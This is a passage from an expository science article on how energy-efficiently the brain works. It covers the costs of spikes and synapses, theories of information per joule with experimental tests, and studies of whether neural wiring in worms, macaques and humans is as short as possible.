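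In the squid axon, the overlap makes the spike travel faster. The axon triggers the animal's escape from predators and fires rarely, so the faster signal is probably worth the energy needed to pump out the extra sodium.

Speed also explains why some neurons use so much energy between spikes. The sound-locating brainstem cells described earlier have very leaky membranes, which let the voltage rise and fall quickly. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* estimates that each of these cells uses 6.2 billion ATP molecules a second to process its inputs, more than four times as much as a pyramidal cell uses in the 2001 budget. Synapses account for about half of that, and the cell's other membrane currents account for the rest. A less leaky cell would use less energy, but its responses to two signals arriving close together would blur.

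A fast-spiking cell may not need every sodium ion it admits. In a model of one, the search lowered the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7. However, the search fixed only the height of the spike and didn't require the adjusted cell to match the real one's top firing rate, so part of the apparent reduction could come from a loss of speed. A fair test would hold both spike height and top firing rate constant.

The minimum energy a synapse needs is harder to determine. A spike has to reach a certain height, which fixes the minimum charge, but a synaptic signal doesn't have to raise the voltage by any particular amount. A synapse could open half as many channels and use half the sodium, but its signal would be weaker and easier to lose in noise. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much information the synapse carries per joule, which can't be worked out from the sodium count alone.

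### Costs that look like waste

Neurons appear to waste some of their energy. Before a synapse releases transmitter, it packs it into membrane bubbles called vesicles. A pump uses ATP to push protons into each vesicle, and a transporter protein then pulls transmitter in, powered by the protons' tendency to escape. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden of nerve terminals*, found that protons keep leaking out of vesicles that are full and waiting, so the pump never stops. The leak accounts for up to 44% of the energy that an axon's ending uses at rest.

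Reducing the proton leak from synaptic vesicles looks like a good way to save energy, but the protons escape through the transporters that fill the vesicles. Evolution might be able to produce a transporter that shuts tightly once the vesicle is full, though nobody has shown that it would still fill vesicles quickly enough. A synapse could also keep fewer vesicles ready, but it might then run out during a burst of spikes. It isn't clear whether synapses could avoid this energy use, and it won't be until someone finds or builds one that leaks less and still performs normally.

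The 44% also applies only to endings at rest, so it can't go directly into the budgets above as a share of the whole brain's energy. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, suggests that older budgets underestimated the energy used by another process, the recycling of used vesicles, on the grounds that recycling becomes much less efficient when ATP production stops. That shows that recycling depends on ATP, but it could do so without using much of it.

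Upkeep may also waste energy. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process at a time in slices of brain from young rats and measured the fall in oxygen use. Cells constantly take apart and rebuild the protein filaments that give them their shape. Rebuilding one type of filament accounted for 25% of oxygen use, and rebuilding another accounted for 22%. Making fats accounted for 18%, while making proteins took little. These percentages are probably too high for an adult brain, because young neurons are still growing and cells in a slice may signal less than they would in a living animal. Neurons also need some rebuilding to change their connections. But no one has calculated the minimum energy that rebuilding requires, as has been done for a spike, so upkeep could waste a lot of energy that existing methods would miss.

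Removing a part that seems wasteful can increase a cell's energy use. Potassium channels that open while a cell is responding to a signal seem wasteful because they let positive charge out as the signal brings it in. But according to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, fruit flies that lack one such channel, called Shaker, have light receptors that use almost twice as much energy.

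### Neurons that use a third of the glucose

Comparing species avoids guessing what evolution could have built. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, although the brains differed greatly in size. In *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, Karbowski (2014) finds this especially striking because neurons in larger brains have longer axons and dendrites. These neurons are also less active on average, which would offset the energy used by the extra membrane.

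Even if all mammals use about the same amount of energy per neuron, measurements in pigeons suggest that this amount isn't close to the least a working neuron needs. Von Eugen and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured pigeons' glucose consumption with a brain scanner and a radioactive form of glucose. An awake pigeon's brain used the equivalent of about 19 million glucose molecules per neuron per second, compared with about 50 million for the human brain, based on the figures given earlier (77 milligrams of glucose a minute and 86 billion neurons).

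Birds also fit more neurons into the same space. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots can solve problems that challenge apes, so small, tightly packed neurons seem able to support complex behaviour. But the glucose measurements come from pigeons, and a crow's neurons may use more energy.

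More efficient spikes can't explain why the pigeon's neurons use over 60% less energy than human ones, because even a perfect spike would save a mammal's cortex only about 4% of its signalling energy. Most of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as smaller cells with less membrane to charge, fewer or weaker synaptic events, lower firing rates or upkeep that uses less energy. Fewer support cells per neuron would also lower the pigeon's figure, which is the energy use of the whole brain divided by the number of neurons alone.

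Cell size is probably part of the answer. Pigeon and human brains use glucose at similar rates, about 27 and 31 micromoles per 100 grams per minute, so the main difference is that each gram of pigeon brain divides its energy among more and smaller cells. But a pigeon's brain is about the size of a rat's, and Lennie notes that rat cortex uses glucose at three times the rate of human cortex. Pigeon tissue therefore uses little energy for a brain of its size, which smaller cells alone wouldn't explain.

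Pigeon neurons use far less energy than typical mammalian ones, so glucose use per neuron in mammals is not a minimum for neurons in general. Mammals don't necessarily waste the difference, because their neurons may connect to more cells, reach further or respond more often. Birds and mammals could both be on the Pareto frontier, with birds favouring many small neurons and mammals fewer large ones. Mammals would be off the frontier if bird neurons did the same work with a third of the energy, and testing that would require measurements of synapses, firing rates and information per neuron in both groups. A different trade-off seems more likely than waste, given how little excess sodium enters a mammalian pyramidal cell, but that evidence covers only spikes. Most of the brain's energy goes on synapses, resting voltages and upkeep, where mammals could still be wasting a considerable amount.

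## Whether the brain's signals carry the most information per joule

Researchers usually measure the efficiency of the brain's signals in bits per joule, the information that a neuron or synapse transmits divided by the energy it uses. The design with the most bits per joule usually transmits much less information than it could, because the last few bits take the most energy.

### Why a neuron should mostly stay silent

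Divide time into bins so short that a neuron can fire at most once in each. If the neuron fires in a fraction p of the bins, at random, the information in an average bin is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. A neuron that only had to transmit as much information as possible would therefore fire in half of the bins.

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, argued that the energy should count as well. If a bin with a spike uses r times as much energy as a silent bin, the average bin uses 1 − p + rp units, where one unit is the energy of a silent bin. The best firing probability is then the one that maximises

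H(p) / (1 − p + rp).

Setting the derivative to zero to find the maximum gives p = (1 − p)^r. If a spike uses the same energy as silence, r is 1 and the best p is still 0.5, but the best p falls to about 0.033 when r is 100.

| Share of bins with a spike | Bits per bin | Energy per bin (r = 100) | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.041 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
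| 10% | 0.47 | 10.9 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50.5 | 0.020 |

The equation makes sense because rare events carry more information. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so at the best firing probability a spike carries 4.9 bits and a silent bin carries 0.049. The spike therefore carries 100 times as much information as the silent bin, and it also uses 100 times as much energy. If the neuron fired more often, each spike would carry less information for the same energy.

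A neuron that fires in 1% or 10% of the bins still achieves more than 80% of the best ratio, so selection for the exact optimal rate would be weak. A real neuron firing at roughly the predicted rate is therefore only modest evidence for the theory.

### Predicted and measured firing rates

Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, take a neuron's maximum rate to be 400 spikes per second. Each bin is therefore 2.5 milliseconds long, and the neuron would transmit the most information at 200 spikes per second. They put observed rates at 10 to 20 spikes per second, and the formula predicts 13 when r is 100.

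That match depends on r, and the value of 100 was only an example. In Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget, a spike and its effects at synapses use about 712 million ATP molecules, while maintaining the resting voltage for 2.5 milliseconds uses 1.1 million. This makes r about 650 and the best rate about 3 spikes per second, close to the 4 used in the budget. Bin length makes little difference. *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina* assumes at least 5 milliseconds between spikes, which halves the most informative rate to 100 per second but lowers the predicted best rate only to 2.6.

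The human cortex fits less well. Lennie's figures imply an r of about 920 and a best rate of 2.2 spikes per second, about 14 times the average of 0.16 that he estimated from the energy supply. At that average rate, a neuron would get less than half of the maximum information per joule. Counting upkeep as part of the energy of silence widens the gap, because it raises the best rate to about 4.5 spikes per second. Either Lennie's estimate is too low, as some of the evidence on firing rates suggests, or the human cortex doesn't maximise information per joule.

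Lennie concluded that spikes use so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) treats this as one of several independent arguments for sparse firing. Another is that, in the theory of memory, a network must keep most of its units silent to store as many associations as possible. Low firing rates would therefore be useful even if spikes used no energy, so they can't by themselves show that evolution selected for saving energy.

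The formula also ignores noise. It counts every pattern of spikes as information, even if the neuron would respond differently to the same stimulus a moment later. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) doubted that a firing pattern that is optimal without noise has any particular value when noise is present, and pointed out that slightly different assumptions lead to other optima. According to *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators*, adding realistic noise makes the problem hard to solve with equations, so researchers need experiments or simulations to find the best ratio.

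### The price of a bit

In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated the energy that cells in the blowfly's eye use to transmit known amounts of visual information. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) cite their work for the estimate that a single chemical synapse uses more than 100,000 ATP molecules, or about 10^-14 joules, to transmit one bit. Other accounts of the same work give about 10,000 molecules, so the figure is best treated as uncertain by a factor of ten.

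Laughlin and his co-workers concluded that it is cheaper to spread information over many weak pathways than to send it through one strong one. The reason is that noise makes information grow much more slowly than energy. Ion channels open and close at random. Doubling their number doubles the signal but increases the size of the noise by a factor of only 1.4, so the ratio of signal power to noise power, S, doubles. Claude Shannon's formula for the information in one reading of such a signal is

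½ log₂(1 + S).

The energy is roughly proportional to the number of channels, and therefore to S. If one unit of energy gives an S of 1, a pathway that uses 15 units transmits 2 bits per reading. The same energy split equally among 15 pathways transmits half a bit through each, or 7.5 bits in total, as long as the pathways carry different information.

By this reasoning, the best pathway would be infinitely weak if pathways used energy only for signaling. Each pathway also uses energy regardless of its signal, such as for its resting voltage and upkeep, and this keeps the best strength above zero. Similarly, in Levy and Baxter's formula, a neuron should almost never fire if it uses no energy while silent. A claim that a cell transmits the most bits per joule therefore depends on which fixed energy uses the researcher has counted.

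### Synapses that lose most of what they receive

Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, tested the idea directly at the synapse where axons from the retina connect to relay cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The relay cells send signals on to the visual cortex. Harris and colleagues stimulated the axons in slices of rat brain, using spike trains that other researchers had recorded from retinas responding to natural scenes.

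Only 19% of the incoming spikes made the relay cell fire. Another 55% raised its voltage without making it fire, and 26% had no detectable effect. The incoming spikes carried 94 bits per second and the outgoing ones 18.3. Each outgoing spike carried about as much information as an incoming one, 4.7 bits compared with 4.9, so the cell lost information by sending fewer spikes.

Harris and colleagues then changed the strength of the synapse artificially. A computer calculated the current that a stronger or weaker synapse would have produced at each moment, and an electrode injected it into the cell. A synapse 12 times as strong as the natural one transmitted the most information, about four times the natural amount, but less than half as many bits per ATP molecule. When they counted only the energy used to reverse synaptic currents, the strength that transmitted the most bits per ATP molecule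 averaged 0.90 times the natural strength. When they also counted the energy used by the relay cell's spikes, it averaged 0.75 times.

Neither average differed significantly from the natural strength, although with only ten cells the experiment could easily have missed a mismatch of 25%. One cell was most efficient at nine times its natural strength. The energy count also left out the energy used to maintain the relay cell's resting voltage and to send spikes along the retinal axon, which is about the same however strong the synapse is. Including it would raise the most efficient strength, perhaps beyond the natural one. The result is still good evidence that this synapse is not built to maximize information, since the strength that would do so is far from the natural one.

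These measurements also allow an estimate of the energy used per bit in a mammal. A spike in a relay cell uses about 20 million ATP molecules and carries 4.7 bits, so the cell's spikes use over 4 million molecules per bit, excluding any used at the synapse.

The slices lacked the cortex's normal influence on the thalamus, and drugs blocked inhibition. Harris and colleagues found similar results without the drugs, and the share of spikes that got through was close to the average of 23% in earlier studies. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) then studied the next connection, from the thalamus to the cortex, using simulations and brain slices. Strengthening or weakening the inputs there also reduced the information transmitted per unit of energy.

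Many synapses lose signals at an earlier stage, by failing to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Levy and Baxter (2002) argued that these failures can also save energy. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs but only one output, which can carry little information. If the inputs supply more than the output can carry, some of them can fail with little loss of information, and each failure saves the energy of a synaptic current.

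But failures save energy in this way only if the lost signals were not important. Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. They compared synapses that always transmitted, synapses that failed at random with a fixed probability, and synapses whose probability of random failure changed during training. The training rule made a synapse more reliable if the task required large changes to its strength, and less reliable otherwise.

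Networks whose synapses had adjustable failure rates needed the least energy for a given amount of information about the digits. Networks with fixed failure rates needed more than those whose synapses never failed. So in this model randomness alone raised the energy needed, and the saving came from concentrating energy on the few synapses that mattered. Deleting unreliable synapses also did less damage than deleting synapses at random. The networks are very simplified and use a synapse's average strength as a proxy for its energy use, so the results show how synaptic failures could save energy in a brain, but not whether they do.

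### Levy and Calvert's energy audit

Levy and Baxter's formula treats a neuron as a sender of signals. Levy and Calvert also wanted to know how much energy goes into working out what to send. They treat this computation as an estimate based on the charge that builds up from the neuron's synapses between one spike and the next. The time between the two spikes represents the estimate.

In their audit, the energy for computation is what the cell needs to reverse the excitatory currents that supply this charge. The energy for communication is what it needs to deliver the result to other cells, which includes maintaining the resting voltage of axons, firing spikes and recycling vesicles. They conclude that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts, which gives the paper's ratio of 35. These figures count only energy supplied as ATP in the cortex, so they are not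 shares of a 20-watt total that covers the whole brain and includes the heat lost in making ATP from glucose. A further 27% of the cortex's energy goes to growing and building synapses, according to *Brain power*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian's commentary on the paper.

Levy and Calvert then used the audit to predict how many synaptic signals contribute to each spike. A neuron that collects more signals before it fires can make a better estimate, but collecting them takes energy, and so does sending the result. They calculated that bits per joule peak at about 2,000 signals per spike. Their estimate of the real number, from anatomical and physiological data, is 2,500.

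This is an impressive match for such a simple theory, but the real number is uncertain. If neurons fire at similar average rates, it equals the number of synapses on a cell multiplied by the share of spikes that get through. Lennie's figures of 17,500 synapses and a 50% success rate give 8,750. Using the 20% success rate that Quanta Magazine reports instead gives 3,500. How well a prediction of 2,000 matches therefore depends on which estimate is used.

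The split between computation and communication is also uncertain. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert's 2020 preprint, gave computation twice as much power as the later version did and estimated that communication used just over 20 times as much power as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) assigned 99.998% of a neuron's energy to communication, which would make the ratio about 50,000. Currents in receiving cells use half of all signalling energy in Howarth and colleagues' rodent budget, but the currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation use less than 3% of the combined 3.6 watts. Differences between species could explain part of this gap but probably not all of it.

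Balasubramanian finds the match interesting but recommends that researchers carefully examine what Levy and Calvert count as computation and how living cells constrain it. He describes communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does, and computation as changing it, as when a cell in the visual cortex responds only to a horizontal bar. By that standard, some of the energy that Levy and Calvert assign to communication arguably belongs to computation. For example, a synapse that often fails to release transmitter changes the signal it passes on, and Levy and Baxter had treated such failures as part of the neuron's processing in 2002. Reclassifying this energy leaves the cortex's total energy use the same, but it can change the ratio of 35 and the predicted number of synaptic signals.

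### Food shortage

If brains balance information against energy, an animal short of food might settle for less information. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested this in male mice. They restricted the animals' food for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 85% of their original weight, and then let them eat their fill before each recording. This separated the effects of long-term food shortage from those of hunger during the recording.

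Excitatory currents in the visual cortex were 29% smaller in these mice than in well-fed ones, so the cells needed 29% less ATP to reverse them. Glutamate-activated channels let less current through, but their number stayed about the same. The neurons still fired as often as those in well-fed mice. Their membranes were less leaky, so a given current changed the voltage by 22% more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold. Neither difference measurably changed the estimated energy use at rest. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cells used ATP more slowly.

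The saving made vision less precise. Because the resting voltage was so close to the threshold, small random fluctuations triggered more spikes. Neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle responded to a range of angles 32% wider, and the mice became worse at telling similar images apart. Their levels of leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, had fallen with their weight, and giving them leptin restored the precision. The loss therefore looks like a regulated response to low energy reserves rather than simply damage from starvation, at least in males. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, indicates that the cortex's response differs between the sexes.

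Padamsey and colleagues also report that food shortage switches off the pathways fruit flies need for long-term memory. When experimenters switched these pathways back on, the flies could form memories again, but fewer of them survived. This directly links the energy used for information to survival, a link that studies of bits per joule usually have to assume.

The mouse experiment is often taken as support for energy-efficient coding, and it does show that the cortex gives up precision to save energy. But it is awkward for the claim that the cortex maximises bits per joule. The design with the highest ratio is the same whether food is plentiful or scarce, so a cortex already at the maximum should have no reason to change. The results fit better if the brain maximises something like

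information − λ × energy,

where λ is the value of a unit of energy in bits. When food is scarce, λ rises and the best design uses less energy. A cortex that follows this rule would have the highest possible ratio only at one particular value of λ.

### The small cost of effort

Bits per joule is even harder to apply to the whole brain, because most of its energy use has no obvious connection to what a person is doing. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that used brain scans of glucose consumption and blood flow, and found that a demanding task adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use. The total changes so little partly because increases in the regions a task needs coincide with relative decreases in a network that is most active at rest.

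Some of the remaining energy goes to upkeep, but much of it goes to signalling unrelated to the immediate task. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that the functions of this signalling include strengthening memories. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that a less active brain would use less energy but respond slowly when a task began. If so, the brain constantly uses a lot of energy to stay ready, and thinking hard adds little to that.

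Nobody knows how much information the brain's resting activity carries. If it carries a lot, the brain may transmit many bits per joule even during daydreaming. If most of it only keeps the brain ready to respond, counting bits would undervalue it, since readiness can be worth the energy even when few signals pass. Jamadar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on how evolution balanced energy against function relies on models and needs to be tested by experiment.

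### Whether evolution selected for bits per joule

Bits measure how much information a signal carries, not how useful it is. Schug and colleagues point out that a flashing advertisement may contain more information than the article next to it, but a reader needs the article. Harris and colleagues counted every bit about the retina's spikes equally, although some must matter more to a rat than others. A synapse that discarded the useless bits would score badly on their measure but serve the animal well.

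*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* instead fixes the task and minimises the energy needed to perform it. Its artificial networks, trained to use little energy, learned to predict their input and inhibit the parts they expected. This resembles the predictive coding that explained the rat retina so well in Młynarski and colleagues' test. The result hardly changed when the assumed energy per spike varied from zero to ten times the original estimate, so it is less fragile than predictions that depend on an exact value of r.

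The energy term in the ratio is also open to question. Nearly all of these models assume that energy use depends on the level of activity. *Temporal smoothness constraints on efficient neurobiological codes imply temporal specialization* (2026) proposes that changes in activity may use energy too, especially in circuits that normally change slowly. If so, slow circuits should represent slowly varying features of the world, and fast circuits should represent the rest. A model that counted only spikes would not predict this.

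Reliability seems to matter most at some synapses. A nerve ending on a muscle almost always makes the muscle fibre respond, and the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing system, is nearly as reliable. Harris and colleagues argue that even these synapses may use no more energy than their task requires, since the calyx releases transmitter more efficiently as it matures. They may well be right, but minimising energy for a required level of performance is a different goal from maximising information per joule.

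There is a good reason to expect the ratio to matter even for an animal that needs a lot of information. In the example with r at 100, a neuron could double its output by firing in about 9% of the bins instead of 3.3%, but two neurons each firing in 3.3% of the bins would transmit the same amount with less energy. As long as the brain can keep adding cells that carry different information, it uses the least energy per bit by running every cell at its best ratio. However, this saves only about 10% of the energy, and the second neuron also takes up space, has to be built and needs its own connections.

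## Whether the brain's wiring is as short as it could be

Extra neurons need extra fibres to connect them, and fibres already fill more than half of the brain's grey matter. In 1899 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that neurons owe their shapes to three laws of economy, which save material, space and signal travel time. He stated the laws without numbers but noticed that they could conflict. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* quotes his remark about "sacrificing economy of matter in favor of economy of time".

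Most later research focused on saving material, usually measured as the total length of the fibres. A nervous system could save length in three ways. Each fibre could branch so that it reaches its targets by the shortest route. Neurons or brain regions could sit where their existing connections are shortest, which researchers call optimal component placement. Finally, the connections could mostly link neighbours. A brain might do well at one of these and badly at the others.

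Suppose four components, A, B, C and D, sit in that order on a line, one millimetre apart, and a wire connects A to each of the others. The wires measure 1, 2 and 3 millimetres, or 6 in total. Swapping A and B reduces the total to 4. None of the 24 possible orders uses less, so the original layout wastes a third of its wire.

That conclusion depends on the calculation's assumptions. If A is an eye that has to stay at the front end, every order of the other three uses 6 millimetres of wire, so the original layout is optimal. If each wire is counted by the square of its length, swapping A and B reduces the total from 14 to 6, a saving of 57%.

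Changing the connections can save more wire than moving the components. If the components stay in their original places and wires run only from A to B, B to C and C to D, the total length is 3 millimetres. But a signal from A to D then has to pass through B and C, and the network may no longer do the same job.

### Evidence for good placement

The best-known evidence for optimal placement comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, most of them in clusters called ganglia. There are about 40 million ways to order eleven ganglia along the body, few enough for a computer to check them all. *Network Optimization in the Brain* (1991) reports that the real order needs less connecting wire than any other. *Component placement optimization in the brain* (Cherniak, 1994) presents this as the most dramatic case of a "save wire" principle that also seems to fit whole brains and single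 cells.

A random ordering of the ganglia would have a 1 in 40 million chance of having the shortest wiring, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. However, the search treated each ganglion as a single component, so it didn't test whether the neurons within each one are also placed to keep wiring short.

The same search is impossible for the cortex because it has too many areas. Cherniak instead used an adjacency rule, which checks whether connected areas also touch. With similar measures, Cherniak's group found optimal placement for 17 visual areas in macaques and 15 in cats, and another group found it for 11 areas at the front of the macaque cortex. The result for the visual areas is in doubt, because *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* cites work in which even these small networks had more wiring than the minimum possible.

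Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, tried to predict where individual neurons sit. They calculated the best layout for 279 of the worm's neurons, holding the sense organs and muscles in place and letting all the neurons move along the body. Most of the predicted positions were close to the actual ones.

The best-fitting prediction came from assuming that the cost of a connection grows with the square of its distance. Under this cost, each connection acts like a spring, and a neuron settles at the average position of everything it connects to, with stronger connections counting for more. The sense organs and muscles keep the network from collapsing to a point.

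It isn't obvious why squared distance should be the right cost, because a fibre twice as long normally contains twice as much material, not four times as much. Chen and colleagues tried several cost functions and favoured the one that fitted best, which weakens their result. Młynarski and colleagues' high scores for the same worm have the same weakness. As Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007) point out, the best layout under wiring economy alone also failed to account for the way the neurons group into ganglia.

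### Layouts that would use less wire

Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, searched for better layouts of the worm's neurons and of 95 areas of the macaque cortex. They kept every connection and changed only the positions. The 95 areas have about 10^148 possible arrangements, so they used simulated annealing. At each step the algorithm rotated three components through one another's positions and recalculated the total wiring length. Early on it often accepted changes that made the wiring longer, which helped it escape local optima, and later it accepted mostly improvements.

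The best arrangements found used 32% less wire for the macaque and 48% less for the worm. In the macaque, the search moved well-connected areas closer to the areas they connect to and moved poorly connected ones to the edge.

Many improvements could be found without a sophisticated search. Swapping the positions of two areas shortened the macaque's wiring in 29% of all possible cases, and swapping two neurons shortened the worm's in 19%. If placement were optimal, no swap would shorten the wiring.

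But some of these exchanges would be impossible in a real brain. The macaque's main visual area covers about 1,200 square millimetres, and one area it could swap with covers about 50. Moving the large area into the small one's place would push the surrounding areas aside and lengthen their connections. Kaiser and Hilgetag also tested exchanges only between areas whose sizes differed by at most 5%. This limit ruled out 96% of the exchanges and reduced the possible saving to 12.5%.

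Allowing only regions of similar volume to trade places makes an even bigger difference in humans. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (Hayward, Huo and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans of 280 adults to map the connections between 82 regions. Rearranging the regions within each hemisphere shortened the wiring by an average of 21.6%, and a shorter layout existed for every person's brain. With the volume restriction, the reduction was 3.4%.

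Neither percentage is a good estimate of how much wire a human brain could save. The larger comes from treating regions as points that can go anywhere, which moves the typical region more than five centimetres. The smaller is probably too low, because it excludes exchanges that might work if neighbouring regions also shifted a little. Both calculations also assume that connections are straight. Hayward and colleagues found that real fibre tracts were on average 78% longer than the straight line between their ends, and this excess varied so much that using real lengths could easily change the ranking of layouts.

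### Why the same worm gets opposite verdicts

Studies have found the worm's wiring both perfect and twice as long as necessary because they used different standards. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* (Gushchin and Tang, 2015) shows how much the choice of standard matters. Gushchin and Tang kept the sensory and motor neurons in their real positions, since these have to reach sense organs and muscles, and moved only the 86 interneurons, whose main job is to connect other neurons. The best layout reduced the total length by 35%. When they minimized squared length instead, the reduction was 64%.

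| Study | What could move | What stayed in place | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherniak | 11 ganglia, in any order | Everything inside each ganglion | Length | No order is better |
| Chen and colleagues | 279 neurons, along the body | Sense organs and muscles | Squared length | Most neurons are near their predicted positions |
| Kaiser and Hilgetag | 277 neurons, by trading places | The set of available positions | Length | 48% saving |
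| Gushchin and Tang | 86 interneurons, anywhere in the body | Sensory and motor neurons | Length or squared length | 35% or 64% saving |

Cherniak's result and Kaiser and Hilgetag's are compatible because they concern different levels of detail. The ganglia can be in the best order while the neurons inside them are in poor positions. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged only the 131 neurons of the front ganglia, the wiring there became 49% shorter. A finer map also has more components and therefore more possible layouts, so it will usually include a way to shorten the wiring that a coarser map misses.

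Chen and colleagues used squared length, as did Gushchin and Tang, but their results point in opposite directions. The two studies held different things fixed and measured success differently. Chen and colleagues measured how far neurons were from their predicted positions, while Gushchin and Tang measured the total squared length. A few very long connections can dominate a sum of squares, so most neurons could be near their best positions while the total stays far above its minimum. Gushchin and Tang found that the possible reduction rose further, to 79% with the third power of length and 86% with the fourth.

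A more basic problem with all of these figures is that they count the same stretch of fibre repeatedly. The calculations add up the straight-line distance between each neuron and every partner, but most of the worm's neurons have unbranched fibres that form synapses with several partners along the way. Gushchin and Tang's total for the real worm is 663 millimetres, or about 2.4 millimetres per neuron, in an animal about 1.2 millimetres long. The percentages measure how close connected neurons are to each other, and the saving in actual fibre could be quite different.

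The order of the worm's ganglia keeps its wiring very short, but its neurons could be closer to the neurons they connect to. Either finding alone would give a misleading picture of the whole nervous system.

### Much better than random

Even where the brain's wiring is longer than the minimum, it is much shorter than it would be if neurons were placed at random. Salova and Kovács (2025), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, studied detailed maps of neurons in a fruit fly's brain, a mouse's visual cortex and a piece of human cortex. They kept the connections and randomly reassigned the neurons' positions. This made the total distance between connected neurons about twice as long in the fly, three times in the mouse and more than six times in the human sample.

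This doesn't mean that human wiring is three times as well optimised as a fly's. Shuffling spreads connections across the whole sample, so a larger sample gives a larger ratio even if the real connections stay the same length. The human map also contains far fewer connections per neuron than the fly's.

A network that mostly connects neighbours easily has shorter wiring than random layouts, because scattering its neurons lengthens the connections. Salova and Kovács found that the chance of a connection falls steeply with distance in all three animals, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 to 12 cell-body widths. Having shorter wiring than random layouts therefore reveals little about how close a network is to the minimum. In Kaiser and Hilgetag's macaque data, every completely random arrangement they sampled was at least 14% longer than the real one, yet almost a third of simple exchanges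 made the real one shorter.

Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, argue for the stronger claim that the human brain's connections determine its anatomy. They mapped the connections of 14 people with brain scans and placed the brain regions at random on a sphere. A computer then moved the regions to shorten the wiring, giving more weight to strong connections. The regions repeatedly settled into an arrangement that resembled the real brain, with the lobes in the right places relative to one another, although positions within the lobes varied. Rewiring 5% of the connections destroyed the resemblance.

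The resemblance, though impressive, is weaker evidence for optimal wiring than it looks. If nearby regions tend to connect, the list of connections already contains much of the information about where the regions are. Someone with a list of which towns have roads between them could draw a rough map, whether or not the towns were in the best places. The result also doesn't show that regions are close together because they connect, since they could instead connect because they grew close together.

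The choice of cost can reverse the verdict for a small part of the brain as well. Smith, Ameen and colleagues (2024), in *The neuroanatomical organization of the hypothalamus*, modelled 26 parts of the mouse hypothalamus, which controls functions such as hunger and body temperature, as spheres that could move but not overlap much. The total distance between the parts was well above the minimum. They then scored each layout by

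efficiency = sum of (connection strength ÷ distance),

which rewards putting strongly connected parts close together. By this measure the real layout was about as good as those that a computer had optimised. In a separate test with 23 of the parts, it did better than 94% of 48,300 random packings.

About 6% of the random packings therefore did at least as well, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Smith and colleagues also proposed the measure themselves, so it needs testing on other parts of the brain. Giving thick bundles more weight than thin ones does make biological sense, and counting every connection equally could miss a layout that keeps the thick bundles short.

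### What longer wires buy

The brain's long connections would be a waste if much shorter ones could do the same work. In Kaiser and Hilgetag's macaque data, more than 10% of connections link areas over 40 millimetres apart, out of a possible 69. To see what these connections contribute, Kaiser and Hilgetag left every component in place and built networks from the same number of connections, using the shortest available. Total length fell by up to 90%, but signals had to pass through more components to reach their destination.

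Each extra step adds delay and noise, and a synapse may fail to pass the signal on at all. A direct connection from the back of the macaque's brain to the front avoids a chain of short ones. Raj and Chen found the same trade-off between wiring and steps in humans. Their algorithms could produce networks with less wiring than the brain's, mainly by replacing connections between the hemispheres with connections to deeper structures. These networks had paths with more steps, and some split into separate pieces.

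This is good evidence that long wires reduce the number of steps, but weaker evidence that they evolved for that purpose. Kaiser and Hilgetag compared each network with versions that had the fewest and the most steps possible, scored as 0 and 1. The real networks scored close to 0, which they took as a sign that brains keep the number of steps low. But randomly connected networks also scored close to 0, between 0.01 and 0.02. Almost any network with plenty of long connections has short paths, so short paths alone can't show that selection favoured them.

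These studies do show that a brain's extra wire reduces the number of steps in its paths. A network can be on the Pareto frontier for wire length and number of steps without having the shortest wires. None of these studies has shown that real brains are on that frontier. To show that, researchers would have to search for networks that use less wire with no more steps, and check whether those networks could still do the brain's work.

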